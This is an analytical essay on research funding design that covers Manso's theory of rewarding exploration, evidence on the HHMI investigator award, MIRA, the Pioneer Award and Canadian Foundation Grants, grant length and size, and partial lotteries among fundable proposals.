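The best-known investigator award comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American philanthropy that supports biomedical researchers at their own universities. In 2011 three economists estimated that an HHMI appointment nearly doubled a scientist's output of very highly cited papers. Many people took this as proof that funders should support people instead of projects. One of the three economists, Gustavo Manso, had developed a theory of why such an award might encourage exploration.

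### Why tolerating early failure encourages exploration

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) asked how an employer who sees only results can get a worker to try something new. In each of the model's two periods, the worker can use a known method, try an untested one or shirk, and the result is either success or failure. The untested method is less likely to succeed at first, but a success would show that it is better than the known one.

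Suppose a scientist's usual method works 50 percent of the time. A new method has a 40 percent chance of working, but if it works once, the chance that it works again is 90 percent. A scientist who always uses the known method can expect one success over the two periods. One who tries the new method, and goes back to the old one if it fails, can expect

0.4 + (0.4 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.06

Trying the new method is therefore worthwhile even though it will probably fail, because the scientist can use the lesson in the next period. In this example, this is true if the new method's initial chance of success is above about 36 percent. The threshold would be lower if the scientist had more periods to use the lesson, or colleagues who could use it too.

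Whether the scientist tries the new method depends on what the funder rewards. The table shows the expected number of rewards in the same example.

| What the funder rewards | Always the known method | New method first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every success | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Every success, but funding ends after an early failure | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Early success only | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Late success only | 0.50 | 0.66 |

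If the funder rewards every success, the scientist gains slightly by exploring, but the gain would disappear if exploring took a little more effort. Ending the grant after an early failure removes nearly all of the gain. If the funder rewards only late success, exploring is clearly better for the scientist.

However, a scientist who expects rewards only for late success could do nothing in the first period and then use the known method. Manso's best contract for exploration guards against this by paying most for two successes in a row. It pays nothing for a success followed by a failure. For a failure followed by a success, it pays just enough to keep the scientist working, so a late success earns more than an early one when the scientist succeeds only once.

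The best contract may even pay for early failure, if failing is the clearest sign that the scientist tried something new. In the example, two successes are a clearer sign than an early failure, because exploring makes two successes 1.44 times as likely (36 percent against 25) and an early failure 1.2 times as likely (60 percent against 50).

The scientist also has to believe that the funder will keep its promise. Manso shows that a series of short contracts can't match the best long one, and sometimes can't encourage exploration at all. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness but also makes the known method more attractive.

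The model shows how to encourage exploration, but a funder still has to judge whether exploration is worth encouraging. In the numbers behind Manso's charts, the known method succeeds 50 percent of the time, while the new one succeeds 30 percent of the time at first and 70 percent after a success. Exploring then yields 0.86 expected successes, compared with 1.0 for the known method. The model also leaves out spectacular early results, which a funder might sensibly reward immediately.

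*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested these ideas in a laboratory, where volunteers ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the "previous manager" described a recipe that made decent profits in the business district. The best strategy was to move to the school district and change nearly everything else.

| Payment | Share who ended in the best location |
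| --- | --- |
| Half of profits in every round | 40% |
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half of profits in the last ten rounds only | 80% |
| Last ten rounds only, but the game ends early if initial profits are low | 45% |
| The same, with compensation if the game ends early | 65% |

Volunteers on a fixed wage explored a lot but carelessly. Only 55 percent of them kept careful notes, compared with 82 percent of those paid for their results in the last ten rounds. This suggests that tolerating failure works better when combined with a reward for later success. The experiment shows that payment terms can change how people search, but Ederer and Manso designed the game so that searching would be rewarded, and a scientist choosing a research topic can't count on that.

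### How the HHMI award differed from a project grant

HHMI's terms resemble Manso's contract. They appear below beside those of NIH's R01, as the 2011 study described them.

| | HHMI award | R01 grant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Five years, usually renewed | Typically three years |
| First review | Lenient, with more interest in new and uncertain projects than in achievements | As demanding as later reviews |
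| If the funder does not renew | Two more years of reduced support | Funding ends |
| Choice of topic | The investigator can change it freely | Tied to a project proposed in advance |

The second HHMI review depended much more on performance than the first, so the program tolerated early failure and rewarded late success. According to Nintil, a blog that critiqued the study in detail, HHMI renews more than 80 percent of its investigators and supports them for a median of 16 years. In the study of renewals described earlier, NIH renewed about 45 percent of grant cycles.

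The study overstates the difference in length between HHMI and R01 funding. Nintil points out that R01s of three years or less were already uncommon by 2011, and that the study's figure came from pooling grants made between 1960 and 2002. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso themselves gave the length of an R01 as three to five years in *NIH Peer Review* (2012). HHMI has since lengthened its term to seven years. The study therefore compares the two funding systems as they were in the 1990s, and is less informative about the choice between them today.

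NIH grantees also had more freedom than the formal terms suggest. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to support three projects. Reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail. NIH awarded the grant and advised Capecchi to drop the third project. But he put nearly all his effort into it, and it worked within four years. The reviewers who considered his renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the technique in 2007.

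Capecchi could change direction on an R01, but he believed that failure would have ended his funding. An HHMI investigator who took the same risk and failed would probably have survived the first review, and would have had two years to find other money after failing a later one. In practice, protection from failure may have been a bigger difference between the programs than freedom to choose a topic.

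### What the study found

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and compared them with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. Because the appointments dated from the 1990s, the scientists' papers had time to collect citations.

The two groups were not equally accomplished, so the researchers gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI investigators. They estimated each scientist's chance of an appointment from characteristics such as gender, degree, career age, NIH funding and the number of high-impact papers from the scientist's own laboratory. In a common version of this method, a prize winner with a 50 percent chance gets a weight of 0.5/0.5, or 1, while one with a 10 percent chance gets 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The researchers used the weights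 in a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how much each group changed after the appointments.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of an HHMI appointment |
| --- | --- |
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers in the top 1 percent by citations | 96% more |
| The same, by a more cautious difference-in-differences estimate | 43% more |
| Flops | 35% more |

A flop here is a paper that drew fewer citations, adjusted for its age, than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. The 43 percent estimate deserves as much attention as the famous 96 percent figure from the same paper.

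HHMI investigators also seemed to change what they studied. After their appointment, their keywords were newer than the prize winners' and had less in common with their own earlier keywords. Papers in a wider range of journals cited their work. The difference in keyword age was small, about 2.7 percent (roughly half a year if the average keyword was 20 years old), and was not statistically significant under the more cautious estimate. Nintil misreads the difference as 0.027 years and calls it negligible.

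### Whether the award caused the difference

HHMI looked for exceptional scientists, and its investigators were already ahead when it appointed them. By Nintil's calculation from the study's data, they had 2.28 times as many papers in the top 1 percent as the comparison group of prize winners, before any weighting. The most successful future investigator had 2.7 times as many as the most successful prize winner. Weighting can't correct for that gap, because no prize winner had a similar record.

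By the end of the data, the investigators had 2.65 times as many top papers as the prize winners. That is only 16 percent above the original ratio, but the totals include papers from before the appointment, so comparing them understates any change. If half of the prize winners' top papers dated from before, the ratio for later papers would be about 3.0, or 32 percent above the original. This rough estimate of 32 percent is much closer to 43 percent than to 96 percent. The weights probably explain part of the gap, since they count prize winners with unusually strong early records more heavily.

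Those prize winners are the ones most likely to have been lucky. Suppose two scientists each published four top papers in the past five years. One normally produces four, and the other normally produces two but had a good run. HHMI's judges meet them both and correctly choose the first. Over the next five years, the HHMI investigator publishes four top papers and the other scientist publishes two. The comparison would make it look as if the award had doubled the investigator's output, even though it had no effect.

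Difference-in-differences doesn't solve this problem, because the two scientists looked equal beforehand and then diverged for reasons unrelated to the award. Nintil sees signs of this in the study's charts. HHMI investigators' output of top papers was already rising before their appointment, while the prize winners' output later fell, and the study doesn't explain the fall.

HHMI's judges had information that isn't in the data, because they interviewed candidates late in the process and could read their papers closely. The statistical model explained only about 16 percent of the variation in who received an appointment. If the rest were luck, HHMI would have been choosing almost at random among similar scientists, which would make the comparison more reliable. Nintil bets that it wasn't luck, and that seems right given how much effort HHMI put into choosing.

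Azoulay and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They interviewed senior HHMI administrators to learn what the judges looked for, and chose their variables accordingly. For example, the judges wanted evidence that a scientist had become independent of former mentors, so the researchers counted the scientist's high-impact papers as last author, the position usually given to the head of a laboratory. They also argued that the HHMI judges were probably no better at spotting future explorers than the panels that chose the prize winners, since similar people served on both.

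Another possibility is that HHMI attracted scientists who already wanted to explore. The researchers replied that scientists couldn't apply on their own, and that universities could nominate only a few. This reply is weak, because a university that knew HHMI's tastes could nominate its boldest scientists. The researchers' better evidence is that, before the appointments, the two groups were well matched in the novelty of their topics and the range of journals that cited them. If HHMI had been choosing habitual explorers, some difference should already have been visible. But the judges may have spotted scientists who were about to change direction, and the researchers admit that they can't rule this out.

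"Incentives and Creativity" argues that if HHMI had simply picked better scientists, those scientists should have had more hits and fewer failures. Instead they had more hits and more failures, as one would expect if they had started taking bigger risks.

The extra flops are weaker evidence of exploration than they first appear, because HHMI investigators also published 39 percent more papers overall, and a larger laboratory doing the same kind of work would also produce more flops. With 35 percent more flops, the share of their papers that flopped was almost unchanged, at about 97 percent of what it would otherwise have been (1.35/1.39). But the share of papers in the top 1 percent rose by about 41 percent (1.96/1.39). Talent alone should have lowered the share of flops as it raised the share of hits, so the results still fit exploration somewhat better than talent alone. They could also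 mean that the committee was good at picking talented people who were ready to take risks.

The study makes it plausible that HHMI's support led to more important papers, but it doesn't establish how many more.

### Money, time, freedom and prestige

Even if the award caused the whole difference, the study can't show which part of the award mattered, because all 73 investigators received more money, a longer commitment, lenient early review, freedom to change topics and a famous title at the same time.

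The difference in results could be due to money. Nintil puts current HHMI support at about $1 million a year, while the average R01 in 2012 was $1.7 million over three to five years, or roughly $340,000 to $570,000 a year. HHMI investigators could also hold NIH grants. Before their appointment they had received 35 percent more NIH money than the prize winners, but by the end of the data their total was 18 percent lower than the prize winners' total. They evidently came to rely on NIH less, though many still used it. The study therefore compares NIH funding with a mixture of HHMI and NIH funding. It can't show what would happen if a funder replaced project grants with investigator awards and spent the same amount.

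Extra money could easily explain why the investigators published more papers. It less obviously explains the higher share of hits and the change in keywords, though a rich laboratory can also afford to try more things. HHMI also requires its investigators to spend 75 percent of their time on research, which may have reduced their teaching and administrative work.

Prestige is the only part researchers have managed to study separately. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, looked at papers that scientists had published before HHMI appointed them. The appointment couldn't have improved those papers, so any rise in citations relative to similar papers by other scientists would reflect the scientist's new status. They found a small, short-lived rise, which MIT News put at about 12 percent above the expected level. The rise was larger when a paper's quality was more uncertain or the scientist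 had been less well known.

A 12 percent rise in citations can produce a larger percentage rise in the number of papers that reach the top 1 percent threshold. The number of papers above a high citation count falls roughly with the square of that count, so if every paper received 12 percent more citations, about 25 percent more papers would pass the same threshold (1.12² is about 1.25). That would be a meaningful share of a 43 percent effect. But the boost was temporary, so it probably affected long-run citation counts less.

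Prestige could also help laboratories recruit, an effect that can't be detected by studying old papers. HHMI laboratories trained about five times as many future winners of early-career prizes as the comparison laboratories. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that adventurous students and postdoctoral researchers may have sought out HHMI laboratories. Some of the investigators' success may have come from attracting people who would otherwise have done good work elsewhere.

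A funder could separate the effect of HHMI's terms from the effect of its money by randomly offering those terms to half of a group of scientists with similar grants, at the same annual budget. Azoulay and Li later argued for such experiments and for grants that allow for failure. Evaluations of similar programs, such as NIH's Pioneer Award, have mostly had to compare winners with people the funder did not choose.

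### Whether the award would work for more scientists

HHMI supports only about 250 investigators, and Nintil reports that Azoulay is unsure how far HHMI's approach could expand. The study included only scientists who were already among the most successful of their generation. Scientists who have spent years building a laboratory and publishing major papers will probably keep working hard even if reviews are lenient. In Manso's model, the threat of losing support is most useful when the main danger is that people will stop working hard, so a funder that offered HHMI's terms to less proven people might need stricter reviews, which would weaken the protection that is supposed to make exploration possible.

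Choosing people would also become harder. HHMI could rely on universities to nominate a few candidates each and then interview the best of them. A funder making thousands of awards would have to rely more on publication records. Those records favor scientists who have already had generous support, and they are poor evidence of what someone would do with more freedom.

Some of the measured benefits can't grow as the program expands. If HHMI laboratories succeed partly by recruiting the boldest young scientists, giving every laboratory the same award would not create more such scientists. The top 1 percent of papers is also a fixed share of all papers, so if every scientist's work became twice as valuable, the average scientist would still have no more papers in that group. This limit hardly affects a study of 73 people, but a funder that gave such awards to a large part of a field would have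 to measure progress another way, such as by counting new treatments that reach patients.

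## Grant length, size and freedom in other programs

Howard Hughes investigators received more money, more years, more freedom and gentler reviews all at once. Length and size also go together in ordinary grants. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* examined 222,041 grants to large US research universities between 2000 and 2012. Each extra year of funding came with about $500,000 more in total, and grants that were both long and small were very rare. The paper concluded that real grants vary too little to separate the effect of length from that of size, so it surveyed professors about hypothetical grants instead.

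### A survey experiment on length and size

Myers and Tham emailed 131,672 professors at about 150 US universities and analyzed the answers of 4,175 who did research. They asked each professor to imagine receiving a grant to spend on any research they liked, and randomly varied its size (from $100,000 to $2 million) and length (from two to ten years). The professors then picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

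The table gives the estimates as the effect, in percentage points, of doubling a grant's length or size. Everyone picked two options, so a gain for one option means a loss for others.

| Change | Share who picked it | Effect of doubling length | Effect of doubling size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expand ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
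| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

After correcting for running ten tests, only three of these ten effects remain statistically significant: the two on speed and the effect of size on ongoing projects. So there is good evidence that larger grants led professors to plan more of what they were already doing, and weaker evidence that they turned away from new directions. One possible reason is that new projects need people who are hard to hire quickly even with more money, such as a postdoctoral researcher with the right skills. These results make it less likely that money alone explains why HHMI investigators changed topics.

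Grant length had almost no effect on risk-taking on average, but the effect differed between professors with and without tenure. Doubling the length raised the share who chose riskier projects by 6 or 7 percentage points more among tenured professors than among the others. The share rose by 3 or 4 points among tenured professors and did not rise among the rest. Myers told Nature (2024) that for a professor on a one- or two-year contract, the difference between a five-year and a ten-year grant matters less than performing well in the next year or two.

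The effect is small even for tenured professors. The survey estimates imply that extending grants from five to seven years, as HHMI did, would raise the share who choose riskier projects by less than 2 percentage points.

These are stated intentions, and professors can easily say they would take risks. Random assignment helps because professors who like to sound bold were as likely to get a short grant as a long one, but not if professors misjudge how they would behave with real money and a real renewal ahead. Only 3.3 percent of those contacted completed the survey, though they resembled the others in funding and publications. Tenure was not randomly assigned, and tenured professors are also older and better known. The difference between tenured and untenured professors also emerged from a search through many characteristics.

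The survey also defined length more narrowly than most funders do. A longer grant in the experiment gave professors more time to spend the same total, whereas a longer HHMI award provides additional years of money and a lenient first review. Professors could spend every version of the imaginary grant as they liked, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether freedom matters.

### How much money researchers would give up for time

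In a second experiment, Myers and Tham offered each professor a short grant of a stated size and asked how large a longer grant would have to be to seem equally good. They assumed that its size would follow this formula:

A₂ = A₁ × (D₁ / D₂)^((1 − γ) / γ)

Here A₁ and D₁ are the amount and length of the short grant, and A₂ and D₂ are those of the long one. The number γ lies between 0 and 1, and is higher the more researchers care about money relative to time. If γ were 0.5, a researcher would accept half as much money for a grant that lasted twice as long. The estimate of γ was about 0.77, which means that a researcher would value $1 million over five years about as much as $810,000 over ten. For the average grant in the experiment, an extra year was worth about $57,000, or 7 percent of the grant's amount.

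Researchers who valued money most relative to grant length tended to be older, do capital-intensive work, be good at raising funds and depend on grants for their salaries. The fifth of the sample expected to care most about money would give up about $44,000 to extend a grant by a year, compared with $71,000 for the fifth expected to care least.

More cautious researchers were also more willing to accept a smaller grant in return for a longer one. A funder that offers longer but smaller grants to encourage risk-taking might therefore attract the researchers least inclined to take risks. Myers and Tham conclude that grant terms probably matter more by changing who applies than by changing what winners do. That is plausible because the effects on researchers' plans were small, but they measured preferences and did not observe anyone choosing where to apply.

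### The NIH Director's Pioneer Award

The Pioneer Award funds individual scientists for five years to do unusually bold research. *An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health Director's Pioneer Award* (Lal, Wilson and colleagues, 2012) studied the first 35 winners, from 2004 to 2006. It used citation measures and expert ratings to compare them with unsuccessful finalists, matched R01 holders and HHMI investigators. To judge results per dollar, it also used random sets of R01 grants that cost about as much in total as the Pioneer awards.

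The Pioneers did at least as well as the finalists and the matched R01 holders, and their combined work had at least as much citation impact as the equally expensive sets of R01s. The Pioneers may have done no better than the finalists and R01 holders, and with 35 winners, only a large difference would stand out from chance.

The finalists are the best comparison group for estimating the award's effect, because the program had also judged them strong candidates. But it still preferred the winners, so selection may explain part of any difference. The comparison at equal cost is closer to the choice a funder faces, and it suggests that giving a lot of money to a few selected people did not reduce impact per dollar. It doesn't show that the award's terms helped. NIH chose the Pioneers individually, whereas the R01s were a random sample, so good selection could have offset a less efficient way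 of spending the money.

HHMI investigators did as well as or better than the Pioneers on every measure. This could mean that lasting support is valuable, since HHMI usually renews its funding, while a Pioneer has to find other money after five years. It could equally mean that HHMI chose scientists with stronger records.

### MIRA: more stability, sometimes for less money

In 2015 the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), the part of NIH that funds much of its basic biology, introduced the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award, or MIRA. The institute aimed to support at least 60 percent of its investigators with R01-equivalent funding through MIRA by 2025, according to *NIGMS Director Highlights MIRA Program at Advisory Council* (Robinson-Hamm, 2022). By 2021 MIRA accounted for more than half of the institute's competitive awards to early-career researchers.

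A researcher makes one MIRA application for all the laboratory's NIGMS-funded work and doesn't have to list specific aims. According to *Mixed feelings about MIRA*, on the Genetics Society of America's blog Genes to Genomes, reviewers focus on the researcher's promise and record, and the award lasts five years, compared with four for most NIGMS R01s. In exchange, the researcher gives up other NIGMS grants and must budget at least 51 percent of their research time for the award. The Good Science Project notes that at universities with high salaries, the researcher's own pay could use up much of the money.

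Myers and Tham estimate that MIRA offered researchers about 30 percent more time and 10 to 20 percent less money in total. Some were happy with this, while others feared having to lay off staff. Early-career researchers often got a better deal. NIGMS reports that their median budget was $250,000 a year before overheads, compared with $210,000 for an R01.

For established researchers, MIRA resembles HHMI in freedom and stability but is nearly the opposite in money. If MIRA made their work bolder, extra money could not be the reason. Differences in grant length and size are also unlikely to explain it, because Myers and Tham's estimates imply that they would change a researcher's chance of choosing any strategy by only about one percentage point. Any large effect would have to come from the freedom to change projects or from easier renewal.

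MIRAs have been easier to renew than R01s. In the first round of renewals, in 2021, NIGMS renewed 86 percent of MIRAs and 45.3 percent of R01s, according to FASEB, a federation of US biological societies. For established researchers, the rates were 94 percent for MIRAs and 48 percent for R01s. For those who had won their first award early in their careers, they were 72 and 33 percent. If the overall rates held in later rounds, about 74 percent of MIRA holders would still have their award after two renewals, compared with 21 percent of R01 holders.

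This stability frees less money for other researchers. Of every 100 MIRAs that come up for renewal, 14 end, compared with 55 of every 100 R01s. The real difference in turnover is smaller because researchers who lose an R01 can win a new one, but a funder that wants new people and topics should still take it into account.

There is much less evidence on the research itself. Robinson-Hamm describes a comparison by the institute in which established MIRA investigators published more papers a year than matched R01 holders. So did early-career MIRA investigators in the first cohorts, but not those in later cohorts, who had had less time to publish. MIRA investigators also applied for fewer grants from other parts of NIH, which probably left them more time for research.

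Matching can't remove the effect of selection when reviewers choose people partly for their past productivity. More importantly, publishing more papers is poor evidence of boldness. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, described earlier, riskier projects produce fewer publishable results. The institute's comparison didn't cover risk, novelty or changes of topic, so it didn't test whether freedom from specific aims leads researchers to explore. This is a serious gap because the program is meant to support most of the institute's investigators.

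### Canada's Foundation Grants

In 2014 the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, Canada's main public funder of health research, began to divide its open competitions between Project Grants and Foundation Grants. A Foundation Grant paid for a researcher's whole program for up to seven years, and reviewers weighed the researcher's record and leadership heavily. In 2019 the agency announced that it would end Foundation Grants, amid concern about how the money was distributed.

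The change let Holly Witteman and colleagues study how a focus on people affects who wins. In a 2019 article in *The Lancet*, they compared applicants of similar age in similar fields. Women's chance of success was about 1 percentage point below men's when reviewers focused on the project, and about 4 points below when they focused on the person. Researchers chose which competition to enter, so the applicants may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that investigator awards can narrow the range of people a funder supports.

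It doesn't show whether the winners did bolder research. Someone would have to follow them and compare their work with that of similar scientists on Project Grants. The closure doesn't show this either, since a program can distribute money unfairly and still encourage its winners to explore.

### Research without competition for each project

Block funding goes to a university or institute, which divides it among its staff, so some researchers don't have to compete for money project by project. If project review makes scientists cautious, those on block funding should do more novel work.

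In a 2018 paper, Jian Wang, You-Na Lee and John Walsh tested this with a survey of scientists in Japan and found the opposite on average. Work with competitive project funding was more novel than work with block funding. This advantage appeared among senior researchers and men, but not among junior researchers or women.

Reviewers may give established scientists the benefit of the doubt when an idea is unusual. The European Research Council's larger penalty for novelty among early-career applicants fits this explanation. But the Japanese projects were not randomly assigned to competitive or block funding, so senior scientists with novel ideas may have been the ones who sought competitive grants, perhaps because their block funding was too small to pay for those ideas. The study gives reason to doubt that replacing competition with block funding would make everyone more adventurous, but it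 is weak evidence that competition itself causes novelty.

Senior scientists in NIH's own laboratories, known as intramural researchers, don't apply for grants. Instead, outside experts review their past work, usually every four years. Zheng, Yang and colleagues, in *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants*, compared 1,594 intramural projects with 97,054 grants to outside institutions, all from 2009 to 2019.

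After adjusting for topic and the researcher's record, they found that outside grants produced papers and citations at lower cost than intramural projects did. But intramural projects cost less per citation from clinical research, such as reports of trials. The pattern held when they matched each intramural project with similar outside grants, and when they raised the overhead costs of outside grants by 30 percent to allow for money that universities spend and don't recover.

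The intramural advantage does not seem to come from doing more research on human subjects, because the longer intramural projects did less of it than comparable outside projects. Zheng and colleagues suggest that NIH may hire scientists whose interests match its mission, but didn't test this. NIH also has its own research hospital, which may help its laboratories' findings reach clinical researchers.

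Intramural scientists, who avoid proposal review, did not do better on most measures, which is some evidence against the idea that reviewing proposals seriously holds back good research. However, universities contribute student labor and equipment, which makes outside research look cheaper than it is. Zheng and colleagues also did not measure risk or novelty, so the results could miss riskier or more novel work by intramural scientists. They left out projects with renewal records because a project's focus can drift over time. This makes sense for comparing costs, but it removes many of the long-running projects that matter most for judging the value of stable support.

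### Security of the grant and of the job

Of the features in HHMI's package, security has the best evidence for encouraging exploration, mainly among researchers who also have secure jobs. This evidence comes from the survey and from research on tenure, which gives security without a larger grant. In the study of US faculty mentioned earlier, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that faculty produced more novel work after tenure, but fewer highly cited papers. They compared people at the same career age who had received tenure in different years, and the change coincided with tenure, so age and experience are unlikely to explain it.

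HHMI investigators, by contrast, had more highly cited papers after their appointment. This may be because they faced a stricter second review, while tenured professors can keep their jobs without further successes. But HHMI also chose exceptional scientists, so the two studies can't show that the later review caused the difference.

Secure funding also has practical benefits, whatever a scientist's appetite for risk. Myers and Tham cite Tham's research on delays in grant renewal, which found that interruptions disrupt laboratories' spending and make it harder to keep skilled staff. A new line of research suffers badly if the only person who knows how to run the experiment leaves.

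More money lets researchers do more, but the survey suggests they would use it mainly to expand existing projects. Freedom to change topics costs funders little and may well be valuable, but every real program described here combines it with other changes, so nobody knows how much it achieves alone.

For researchers without tenure, a longer grant may do little to promote exploration if their employment contract ends first. A funder that wants them to explore could guarantee their salaries for the length of the grant, with one demanding review near the end. This follows from Manso's theory and the split in the survey, but it remains a prediction because the survey did not vary how long the professors' jobs would last.

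## Lotteries among fundable proposals

Giving a researcher years of freedom makes it more important to choose the right person. Funders use partial randomization because they worry that reviewers can't reliably distinguish between proposals of similar quality. The funder uses peer review to remove weak proposals, and usually to identify the best ones, then draws lots among the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began doing this in 2013, and funders in Germany, Switzerland, Austria and Britain have since tried it.

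### How the draw works

Suppose a funder receives 100 applications and can pay for 20. Reviewers agree that 10 are outstanding and 50 aren't good enough. The funder pays for the 10, rejects the 50, and draws lots among the other 40 for the remaining 10 grants. Each of the 40 has a 25 percent chance.

If the funder had followed the reviewers' ranking, the last ten grants would have gone to the proposals ranked 11th to 20th. In the lottery, those proposals win 2.5 grants on average and the proposals ranked 21st to 50th win the other 7.5, so the lottery changes who gets seven or eight of the 20 grants. If reviewers had named 16 clear winners and only 12 borderline proposals, the lottery would change who gets fewer than three grants on average.

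In practice the draw can matter even less. Davies and Ingram, in *Sceptics and champions*, describe a trial at the University of Leeds, which was funding projects to improve its research culture. Pairs of reviewers answered six yes-or-no questions about each of 26 new applications. Fourteen failed, and six passed every question and won funding. The other six passed five questions, but there was only enough money left for one, so the university drew lots. By contrast, the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, draws among all the applications that pass its quality threshold, about 60 percent of the total.

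### Finding the band

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses statistics to decide which proposals are too close to separate. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, explain the method. Panel members score proposals from 1 to 6, and a model breaks each score into four parts:

score = overall average + proposal's quality + panel member's leniency + noise

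This corrects for harsh and generous panel members. It also gives a range of plausible values for each proposal's quality, from which the funder can calculate the probability that one proposal is better than another. A proposal's expected rank is then

1 + the sum of the probabilities that each other proposal is better

If a proposal has three rivals whose probabilities of being better are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, its expected rank is 2.6. The funder sorts proposals by expected rank and draws a provisional funding line at the last one it can afford. It also calculates a 50 percent credible interval around each expected rank, a range that has an even chance of containing the true rank. Proposals whose interval crosses the funding line go into the lottery.

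Heyard and colleagues tried this on fellowship applications from February 2020. Three of the five panels would have needed no lottery, because a clear gap separated the winners from the rest. The medical panel discussed 14 proposals and could fund seven. It would have funded five outright, rejected five, and chosen two of the other four by lottery. Across all five panels, the lottery would have decided four of 32 fellowships.

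The band is this narrow partly because the funder chose a 50 percent interval. Heyard and colleagues call this a political choice, made to keep the lottery groups small because lotteries are controversial. A 95 percent interval, the usual standard in science, would be nearly three times as wide if the uncertainty followed a normal distribution, and would put many more proposals in the draw. A funder can use statistics to estimate how uncertain a ranking is, but still has to decide how much uncertainty justifies a lottery.

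### How much reviewers disagree

The usual argument for a lottery is that chance already decides many grants. Wang describes a 2011 study in which Graves and colleagues took the scores of 2,705 Australian grant applications and repeatedly redrew the reviewers at random to see which would have been funded. Of the 620 applications that had received funding, 59 percent missed out in some of the redraws. Only 9 percent of all applications were funded every time.

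The 59 percent counts an application that lost in one redraw out of a hundred the same as one that lost in half of them, so it doesn't mean that 59 percent of the grants had only even odds of being funded. But other studies also find large disagreements. In one competition, the top-ranked proposal would have missed the cutoff between 9 and 35 percent of the time, depending on which two reviewers read it.

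Discussion doesn't reliably make panels agree more. When two Finnish panels assessed the same 65 proposals, their agreement was only 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores they gave after meeting agreed no better than the averages of their reviewers' individual scores. Adding reviewers makes average scores more precise, but slowly. Suppose reviewers' scores for the same proposal have a standard deviation of one point. With four reviewers per proposal, the difference between two proposals' averages has a standard error of √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 0.7 points. Reducing that to 0.14 points would take 100 reviewers per proposal.

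Disagreement matters most in the middle of the ranking. In the Swiss fellowship panels, which discussed only middling proposals, differences between proposals explained 31 to 50 percent of the variation in scores. In panels that scored every proposal for ordinary project grants, including the very good and very bad, the figure was 82 to 85 percent. Reviewers may have been just as careful with the middling proposals, but these were much closer together in quality, so the same amount of noise could easily reverse their order. This supports a lottery among middling proposals but not one among all applicants.

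### Whether scores predict results

Peer review scores can be useful even when they are noisy. In a 2015 study of more than 130,000 R01 grants, Li and Agha found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer publications and 14 percent fewer patents. The association remained after they accounted for the applicant's record, career stage and institution. If it also holds among borderline proposals, choosing among them by lottery ignores useful information.

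Others doubt that it does. Fang and colleagues reanalyzed the same data in 2016, keeping only grants that had scored in the top 20 percent, and found that scores predicted productivity poorly. Wang reported that the scores of 6,873 grants from NIH's heart, lung and blood institute hardly predicted which ones would produce a paper in the top tenth by citations. Given one grant that produced such a paper and one that didn't, the one that did would have the better score 52 percent of the time.

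These findings are compatible because scores can be related to average results across a very large sample and still be nearly useless for choosing between two good proposals. Both kinds of study are also limited because they observe results only for funded grants. If reviewers had already removed all the bad projects, the scores of the remaining ones might predict very little even though review had worked well.

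The case for a lottery depends on whether scores predict results just above and just below the funding line. The extra R01s that the same institute funded with stimulus money, described earlier, did about as well per dollar as those above the line. In Wang's study of rejected conference papers, by contrast, the papers with the highest average scores were later cited more than a random sample. But Wang sampled from all the rejected papers, including weak ones that a funder would have screened out first, so the comparison exaggerates what a partial lottery would lose.

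Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV* sensibly concludes that reviewers do much better than chance overall, particularly at predicting the most influential work, but can't tell what to fund in a "messy middle" of proposals. A lottery confined to that middle would probably cause only a modest loss. Suppose that, in the example with 100 applications, the proposals ranked 11th to 20th would produce 10 percent more than the average borderline proposal. Because the lottery decides half the grants, the program would lose about 5 percent of its output. A funder might accept that in exchange for fairer treatment, less work or bolder projects, if the lottery achieves any of them.

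### Who applies and who wins

The British Academy introduced its lottery in 2022 for grants that last up to two years. Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial* reports that applications have risen by about 70 percent, from around 600 a round to more than 1,100 in the latest one. (Those two figures imply a rise of more than 80 percent, so the 70 percent may be an average over several rounds.)

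The mix of applicants also changed. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage made up 13 percent of applicants before the change and 19 percent afterwards, and their share of awards rose from 11 to 17 percent. Black or Black British researchers went from 3 to 4 percent of applicants and from 2 to 3 percent of award holders. The share of awards going to independent researchers or to institutions outside Oxford, Cambridge and London rose only slightly, from 85 to 87 percent.

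Most of the change in awards came from the change in applicants. If the success rate of Asian and Asian British applicants relative to others had stayed the same, their share of awards would still have risen to about 16 percent (19 × 11/13). So fairer selection accounts for at most about one of the six percentage points, and even that is uncertain because the figures are rounded. Their share of awards is still slightly below their share of applications. A fair draw can't cause such a gap on average, so it reflects either luck or the screening stage, where Fellows of the Academy still judge every proposal.

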